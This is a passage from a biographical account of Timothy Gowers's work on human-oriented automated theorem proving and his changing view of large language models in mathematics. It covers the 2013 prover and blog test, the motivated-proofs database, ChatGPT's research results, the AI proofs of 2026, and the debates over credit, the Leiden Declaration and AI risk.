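3. Since $A$ is open and contains $x$, there is some $\eta > 0$ such that every point closer than $\eta$ to $x$ is in $A$. The program records this and deletes the two statements it has used. It then repeats the whole process for $B$ and gets a number $\theta$. A person would just write "similarly", but the program can't recognise the symmetry.
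4. No forward deductions remain, so it suspends $\delta$. From now on it treats $\delta$ as a fixed number of unknown size, with a label to record that $\delta$ must not depend on $y$. It can now assume that $d(x,y) < \delta$, and its targets are "$y$ is in $A$" and "$y$ is in $B$".
5. Working backwards, it replaces these targets with $d(x,y) < \eta$ and $d(x,y) < \theta$.
6. According to the library, $a < b$ and $b \le c$ together give $a < c$. It is therefore enough to have $\delta \le \eta$ and $\delta \le \theta$.
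7. The library has a standard solution for this, which is to let $\delta$ be the smaller of $\eta$ and $\theta$. No targets are left, and the program stops.

The program turns this into prose by filling in a sentence template for each type of move. A forward deduction, for example, becomes "since" followed by the facts used and then the conclusion. The text is correct but repetitive, because the reasons given often repeat the previous sentence. A second pass removes this repetition, for instance by changing "since $A$ is open and $x \in A$" to "therefore, since $A$ is open".

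The sentences follow the order of the moves and include all the working. Ganesalingam and Gowers insisted on this because a program could in principle find a proof by a huge mechanical search and then print a tidy, human-looking version. They spent only about ten days on the prose, and they took the success of such crude methods as evidence that the underlying reasoning was human in style.

### The blog test

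They asked an undergraduate and a doctoral student to write out proofs for five problems that the program had solved, without telling them why. In March 2013 Gowers posted all fifteen proofs on his blog in random order and invited readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style. He didn't mention a program, and nobody suspected that one was involved. But readers criticised the program's proofs, and for most of the problems they preferred the human ones.

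In a second post he revealed that a program had written one proof in each group of three, and asked readers to identify it. Ganesalingam and Gowers published the votes in April. The table shows the percentage of voters who picked each proof as the program's.

| Problem | Votes | Program (correct) | Undergraduate | Doctoral student | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 50% | 22% | 18% | 10% |
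| 2 | 476 | 57% | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 377 | 43% | 28% | 17% | 13% |
| 4 | 322 | 50% | 25% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 368 | 61% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so readers could tell the difference to some extent, but not reliably. On the first problem, 206 people said they were sure but were wrong.

Nobody knows how many of the voters were mathematicians, so the test couldn't show whether the program would fool experts. A link on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, brought in many votes within hours, although the proportions hardly changed. The format was somewhat unfair to the program, because many readers noticed that one proof in each group ended with "we are done". But the choice of problems favoured the program, because its prose read well on all five, and its developers admitted that on new problems the wording tended to be slightly odd in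 places.

In any case, the votes were about the writing. Existing programs could already solve all of these problems, and this one could not argue by contradiction or do algebra. When asked to show that the intersection of two subgroups is a subgroup, it made pointless deductions about inverses. It tended to fail on new problems for small technical reasons, but it would stop after a few sensible steps, whereas a search-based program might have produced pages of garbage.

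The paper appeared in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2016, according to a 2022 publication list from the Collège de France. Gowers also worked on low-search provers with Ed Ayers and Bhavik Mehta. In his July 2017 talk *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, he predicted that computers would probably overtake people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". He still expected to reach that point by studying how people find proofs. His later projects kept the hypotheses and targets, the fixed list of moves and the suspended variables from 2013.

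### How can finding proofs be feasible?

In April 2022 Gowers got a grant from the Astera Institute, a non-profit that funds research, to build a team. He reported in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* that the grant would pay for up to three doctoral students and two postdocs, initially for about three years. He set out his plans in a 54-page manifesto.

Gowers wanted to explain how mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, even though Alan Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Even for proofs up to a given length, there is no practical method unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. His broad answer was that mathematicians consider only a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. He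 wanted to know what that structure is and how people use it to prune the search tree, the branching set of possible lines of attack, so severely that they rarely need to backtrack. He thought that letting a program search through "silly" options would avoid this central question.

This approach is often called "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Researchers analyse how people do a task until they understand it well enough to write a program that does the same. Gowers agreed that it had gone out of fashion for good reasons. Nobody can write down rules for telling a picture of a dog from a picture of a cat, but a neural network can learn to do it from examples. In April 2022, however, he thought machine learning was still weak at reasoning, common sense, learning from a few examples and transferring a skill from one task to another. He also thought it produced sophisticated mimicry, whereas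 mathematics needs genuine understanding. After readers commented, he added a note saying he had been unaware of progress already made on some of these points. He suggested a compromise: hand-written methods would narrow the next step down to a few options, and a trained system would choose between them.

The AI researcher Zhangir Azerbayev replied the same day in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022), giving the project an "exceedingly low" chance of producing a prover as good as a person. He argued that in vision, language and board games, programmers who wrote rules by hand kept finding cases the rules didn't cover, and every new rule exposed more. The successful systems had learned procedures too complicated for anyone to write down. Azerbayev thought finding proofs was probably similar, since it seems harder than playing Go. If the human method were simple enough to write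 down, he reasoned, teachers would surely have discovered much of it by now, and students could learn from a book what they now learn by doing many exercises.

Ganesalingam and Gowers had made almost the opposite prediction in 2013. They quoted Alan Bundy, a pioneer of human-oriented proving, who argued that researchers who add crude rules of thumb without understanding why they work will make fast progress at first and then get stuck, because different proofs need the rules changed in conflicting ways. Azerbayev was right about what would work in practice, because the systems that prove research-level theorems in 2026 learned to do it from data. But he had also called Gowers's theoretical questions some of the most profound in the subject, and he said that a prover without any understanding of why proofs can be found would be unsatisfying.

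### Motivated proofs

The group set out to make the theory precise by finding a limited set of moves that would generate every proof a person would call motivated. A proof is motivated, in Gowers's sense, if its presentation makes clear where each idea comes from. The philosopher Rebecca Morris had already proposed a definition of the term in *Motivated Proofs* (2019). In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) gives a clear example of the opposite, a rabbit out of a hat, which is the choice of an object that isn't in any sense present in the problem so far. On its website, Human-Oriented Automatic Theorem Proving, the group asks contributors to be reluctant to add new types of move, so that the list doesn't grow indefinitely.

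In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), Gowers invited the public to help collect such proofs. In one of his examples, the goal is to show that $f(z) = 1$ for some $z$, where $f(x) = \exp(p(x))$ and $p$ is a polynomial. The intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values, comes naturally to mind because $f$ is obviously continuous and the theorem's conclusion has the same form as the goal. Using the theorem is therefore a motivated step. As a rule of thumb, Gowers counts a result as obvious if it is among the first things ChatGPT suggests when given a prompt that doesn't reveal the answer. When he tried this example, the theorem was ChatGPT's second suggestion.

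The system also restricts how a user may produce an object with a required property. The user can pick something already in the problem, or an extreme or very simple case. The user can also postpone choosing the object, as the 2013 program did with $\delta$, and collect the properties it would need for the proof to work. A user who is stuck may also ask a related question, perhaps by dropping a hypothesis or looking at a special case.

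Some well-known proofs will be hard to fit into this format. Gowers mentions the solution by Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how large a set of strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 can be without containing a three-term progression, where strings are added without carrying. Ellenberg and Gijswijt's proof uses polynomials in a way that looks like magic. They took the idea from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach, where it appears in the first lemma with almost no explanation.

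To keep rabbits out, the group is building a platform where users can't type mathematics and can only select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus and accept or reject obvious suggestions. They therefore have to generate every object they want to use. In the prototype of September 2025, an LLM carries out the moves and the user watches for mistakes. Gowers already saw that a rabbit might slip through, because an LLM could make a brilliant suggestion that would count as obvious under the rule of thumb. This has become a bigger problem as LLMs have improved, and he planned to pay moderators to check entries.

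Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets pay for the work through their AI for Math Fund, which chose it as one of 29 projects. Gowers hoped to have the interface ready by the end of 2025 and about 1,000 proofs in the database by September 2027. When he demonstrated the platform at the Newton Institute in Cambridge on 31 March 2026, it was still "very preliminary", according to the University of Cambridge announcement. Anand Tadipatri, a member of the group, had built most of the platform.

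The proofs are meant for students who want to learn how to do research and for training AI. In his abstract for the talk, *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers (2026) wrote that the usual style of mathematical writing is a problem for both, because definitions and lemmas seem to come out of nowhere and turn out to be useful only much later. In September 2025 he had argued that LLMs trained on such writing learn to guess an answer and check it, and that without better data they would plateau and struggle with research-level problems. Just over a year later, an LLM had proved Erdős's conjecture on arithmetic progressions.

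## Large language models and his change of view

Gowers had started to revise his forecast several months before that. In late April 2026 he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model he had free access to, on some open problems in additive combinatorics. He reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (May 2026) that it had produced "a piece of PhD-level research in an hour or so". LLMs had already solved several of Erdős's problems by then. He wrote that people could laugh this off at first, because many of the answers were already in the literature or followed easily from known results, but that they were now doing so less.

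### The test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

The problems came from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. A paper that introduces a new quantity usually raises more questions than its author has time to think about properly, so some are likely to be fairly easy. Supervisors used to find good first problems for research students in such papers.

Nathanson's questions are about the sumset $A+A$ from Freiman's theorem, the set of all sums of two members of $A$, where a member may be added to itself. The set $\{0,1,2,3\}$ has seven different sums, the numbers from 0 to 6. The set $\{0,1,4,6\}$ has ten, the most that four numbers can give. A set that reaches the maximum for its size is called a Sidon set. In general, $k$ numbers have between $2k-1$ and $k(k+1)/2$ different sums, and every size in between occurs. Nathanson showed that sets of numbers no larger than $2^k-1$ are enough to produce all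 these sizes, and asked whether smaller numbers would do. For $k=20$ his bound is more than a million, but the only obvious obstacle to using smaller numbers is that a set with 210 different sums, starting from 0, must contain a number of at least 105.

ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a bound proportional to $k^2$, which is the best possible apart from the constant. It wrote this up as a preprint in about two and a half more minutes, and Gowers then convinced himself that the argument was correct. He thinks that Nathanson's proof, which uses induction, amounts to combining an arithmetic progression with a Sidon set made of powers of 2. ChatGPT instead used a kind of Sidon set that specialists know well and that has much smaller numbers. Using a different Sidon set is an obvious idea once Nathanson's proof is described this way, but Gowers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had found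 it by that route.

Gowers then asked about sums of $h$ members instead of two. He was much less optimistic, because for larger $h$ some of the sizes between the smallest and the largest never occur. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which sizes do occur when $k$ is large, but the numbers in his sets grew exponentially with $k$. ChatGPT had to tighten Rajagopal's argument.

| Gowers's request | Time taken | Result |
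|---|---|---|
| Improve the bound for general $h$ | 16 min 41 s | Exponential in $k^\alpha$, for any $\alpha > 1/2$, instead of in $k$ |
| Write it as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | Rajagopal thought it looked correct |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | A plan with a few technical statements to check |
| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | Checks completed |
| Write it as a preprint | 31 min 40 s | Rajagopal judged it almost certainly correct |

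Rajagopal's sets had used geometric series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64. Sums of four members of this set are all different except for coincidences like $1+1+1+1 = 4+0+0+0$ and $4+4+4+4 = 16+0+0+0$. Each coincidence reduces the number of different sums by one, so changing the length of the series adjusts the size of the sumset. But the terms grow exponentially. ChatGPT started with numbers $u_1, \dots, u_r$ whose short sums never coincide, and included both $u_i$ and $4u_i$ for each $i$. Each pair gives a coincidence of the same kind, but the pairs don't form a chain, so the numbers can stay much smaller. Rajagopal described the result as "half a geometric series squeezed into a polynomial interval".

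In a guest section of the post, he called the first improvement a routine modification of his own work. He found the second original and clever, the sort of idea he would be very proud to have after a week or two of thought. The bound is still crude. He calculates that it is about $k^{10h^3}$, or $k^{270}$ for $h=3$, while the best known lower bound is of order $k^3$.

Gowers said his own mathematical input was zero. Rajagopal did contribute something by asking ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets of smaller numbers could imitate his geometric series, though he had no idea of the answer. ChatGPT had also speculated about how to reach a polynomial bound, so it's hard to say how much his question helped. Gowers judged the result to be "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". It relied very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, but a student would have needed quite some time to digest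 those and see where to improve them.

### PhD training

Gowers worried mainly about what the test meant for beginners. One way to get a student started is to offer a fairly gentle open problem, and LLMs could now solve those. A newcomer would have to prove something that LLMs can't, whereas before it was enough to prove something new and interesting. He added that students can use LLMs too, so their task is really to do with an LLM what the LLM can't do alone. He also didn't know how far his conclusions applied outside combinatorics. In other areas mathematicians often start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads, and it wasn't obvious to him that LLMs could tell interesting observations from dull ones.

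He still saw good reason to spend years struggling with hard problems, because people who solve them learn how problem-solving works in a way that readers of other people's solutions don't. He expected them to be better at using AI too, much as good programmers get more out of AI coding tools. But he warned those hoping for a kind of immortality through a theorem that this might not be possible for anyone for much longer. A student starting in autumn 2026 would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and he guessed that by then research would have changed "out of all recognition".

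### Wide knowledge, many attempts and "nose"

By August the problems were harder. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major ones, including a question about multicolour Ramsey numbers that Gowers had once worked on and had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. The question is how many points there can be if every pair is joined by a line in one of $k$ colours and no triangle has all three sides the same colour. The maximum turned out to grow faster than exponentially in $k$.

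In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers observed that the most famous LLM results were nearly all examples or counterexamples. He argued that a special talent for statements of the form "there exists an object such that ..." can't explain this. Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes has almost the same logical form as a 1981 result of Gluskin, who constructed pairs of $n$-dimensional normed spaces that are about as different from each other as possible. Yet everybody would call the first a theorem and the second an example. Proofs of general statements are also full of smaller searches for something that exists, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work.

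His own explanation was that LLMs have extensive mathematical knowledge and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. This suits problems that can be solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. It particularly suits some ways of finding examples, such as going through familiar objects or picking one at random. Other ways need more judgement. One can leave an object unspecified and collect the properties it needs, as his 2013 program did in a simple way, or repeatedly repair a failed guess, but in both cases it helps to know whether one is making progress.

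Gowers called this ability a "nose", which lets people prune the search tree. His impression was that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro didn't quite have it yet. It would often say that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times with no obvious progress. He thought this might be because published proofs rarely contain examples of good and bad directions for LLMs to learn from, and because a system that can search so much gains less from pruning. Experts' reactions gave this some support, since they were often amazed by a solution but found on closer inspection that the approach wasn't very novel. But he admitted that he had no scientific evidence. He suggested testing weaker models that had been partly shielded from the literature, and he expected LLMs to acquire a nose, probably quite soon.

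He also said that a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that they had. The cap-set proof greatly improved on the previous bounds with a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians then rushed to learn what else they could do with the method.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Part of Gowers's August argument went out of date within two months. He had reasoned that if LLMs were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would produce "much more of a flood of results", and since no flood had come, he inferred that they weren't. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release of 6 October. The release doesn't prove that LLMs were now better at everything, but he could no longer use the lack of a flood as evidence that they weren't.

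On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted every step. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog that month. The theorem is about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers using the formula for the better-known determinant without its minus signs. No method can compute the permanent with a number of additions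 and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

Gowers's August and October essays predate these proofs, so they contain no verdict on them. The Riemann proof surprised people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. But Gowers's test requires a surprising method that people take up because they have understood it, and Claude's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. The theorem is now certain, so the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go too far in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* when they argue that it is not a proof because it gives people no insight. They are right, though, that a reader can't yet learn from it what mathematicians learned from the few pages on cap sets.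 This may change. Within five days there was a version of 76,000 lines, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a packed talk in Gowers's own department.

### The bitter lesson

One of Gowers's main reasons for studying how people find proofs was that he hoped to extend the range of problems a computer can solve. "That ship has sailed now, and that saddens me," he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* in July 2026. By then GPT 5.6 Pro had solved two problems that he liked and had thought hard about with younger collaborators, each at the first attempt. He felt as though someone had pulled the rug from under his feet, although he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved.

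In September Gowers wrote that his group had had to accept the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods using more computing power then outperform those programs. Azerbayev had made much the same objection to Gowers's project in 2022. Gowers said the group had always known that general methods might overtake its approach, but not that it would happen so fast.

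He still thinks the work is worth doing, though he calls it a tougher sell. Even if mathematicians can use LLMs as black boxes, how people find proofs remains an interesting question, and the success of LLMs by a different route hasn't settled it. The group's main current project is the database of motivated proofs, which remains more useful than a new prover would have been because students can use it too. Gowers also uses AI in his ordinary research. In July he said he had just used Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to translate a complicated paper into Lean without needing to know any Lean.

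### Why he didn't sign the Leiden Declaration

The Leiden Declaration came out of a workshop on mathematics and AI in September 2025. Gowers took part, but he is not among the more than 3,000 people who have signed. The declaration sets out values its supporters want to preserve: proofs should give certainty and understanding, anyone should be able to check them without proprietary equipment, and named authors should take credit for their results and responsibility for any errors. The supporters fear that AI companies will announce results before anybody can evaluate them, use published work without citing it, and steer research towards whatever their systems do well.

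Gowers was glad the declaration existed and agreed with most of it, but he found it too confident in places, above all about credit. He imagined a future AI that reads the literature, solves problems, has a proof assistant check the solutions and explains them well to anyone who asks. No person could then take credit or responsibility. He would be sad to lose the pleasure of solving problems, but he didn't think the pleasure of a tiny number of people was a good enough reason to do mathematics the hard way. He suggested that people might get used to theorems without owners, since most stars have no names.

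Gowers wants to protect mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the tradition would take decades. AI could have the same effect more slowly if people no longer had a reason to spend years becoming experts. To prevent this, he proposes that if one person gets an LLM to solve an important problem and another digests the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, the second should get most of the credit. He himself raised the objection that a future version of ChatGPT might write the ideal textbook for each reader.

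Gowers also had smaller disagreements with the declaration. It asks companies not to train on papers without consent, but nearly all papers are on arXiv, and authors are usually delighted when a person learns from their work. Gowers could imagine reasons to object when a machine does so, but thought those reasons needed more argument. The declaration also insists on peer-reviewed publication. Gowers, who has campaigned for years to change how journals work, would see it as a benefit if a flood of AI papers made the present system unsustainable. After the April test he had suggested a separate repository for AI results, which would accept a result only if a mathematician had vouched for it or, preferably, a proof assistant had verified it. He fully shared the worry about researchers who can't get access to good models.

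### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, 25 Fields medallists released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao posted on his blog. A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

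The medallists argue that famous problems were useful as landmarks. For generations, anyone who solved one almost had to find new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could appear in a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of better understanding. AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and can get the solution without the understanding, often announcing it before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work. This also harms students, since supervisors choose problems partly to develop their students' skills. The medallists accept that AI could speed up genuine study, but they object to optimising for solutions at the expense of understanding, and they expect other professions to face the same difficulty.

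Gowers agreed that there was a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he had tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences of those are 12, 18, 24, and the next differences are all 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he met them again in lessons.

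Gowers objected to the letter's claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A quarter of a century earlier, his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" had distinguished mathematicians who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems from those who solve problems mainly to understand. Most fall somewhere in between, and Gowers, who is nearer the first group, thought this variety had been good for the subject. He didn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided, and said he wasn't joining an opposing camp.

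This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it doesn't refute most of the medallists' argument. Problem-solvers also rely on the ideas that other people's solutions used to bring, so the loss the medallists describe would hurt both cultures. Their "human transmission chain" is very close to the mathematical culture that Gowers had said in July he most wanted to protect. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, made a sharper criticism in a reply published by Proofs and Prompts. He pointed out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together in the same way. The medallists could answer that this takes experts years, and that the rush of announcements leaves no time for it.

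### Ties to OpenAI

In the same September post, Gowers described his connections with OpenAI and hoped readers wouldn't dismiss his views because of them. He had contacts in its mathematics group. The company gave him access to some models before release, typically by a few days, and free use of the Pro versions afterwards, but it had never paid him.

Four days later he appeared as one of the nine unpaid members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of the nine about an external advisory board, and with its agreement they instead set up an independent group to advise any AI company. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the medallists' letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that only the nine take part in their discussions and that they have signed nothing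 limiting what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The October release still drew the complaints that the group was meant to prevent. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) praised some of the ideas as tremendous but called the papers "atrociously written" and said that they broke the community's rules on attribution. AGMAI can only advise, and the companies remain responsible for release decisions.

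### The pace of AI and the risk of extinction

Gowers wrote in July that he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly, but that he saw no practical way to slow it down. He thought LLMs would eventually surpass people at every part of mathematics, possibly within two or three years, though he didn't rule out a longer period in which people could still do interesting work with AI's help.

He has been more hesitant about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed. He explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026) that he was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, but that he didn't know how worried to be and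 the stakes were very high. Tsimerman argues that even reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, although he accepts that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematicians can.

Until recently Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared, and argued mainly that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026 he counted his earlier arguments among those that occur to people first and have long had standard replies. He had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. When he explained why he had joined the panel, he gave no probability of his own and said he was far too uncertain to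 persuade anyone of a particular position. He hoped only that people who dismiss the risk would first look up the replies to their arguments.
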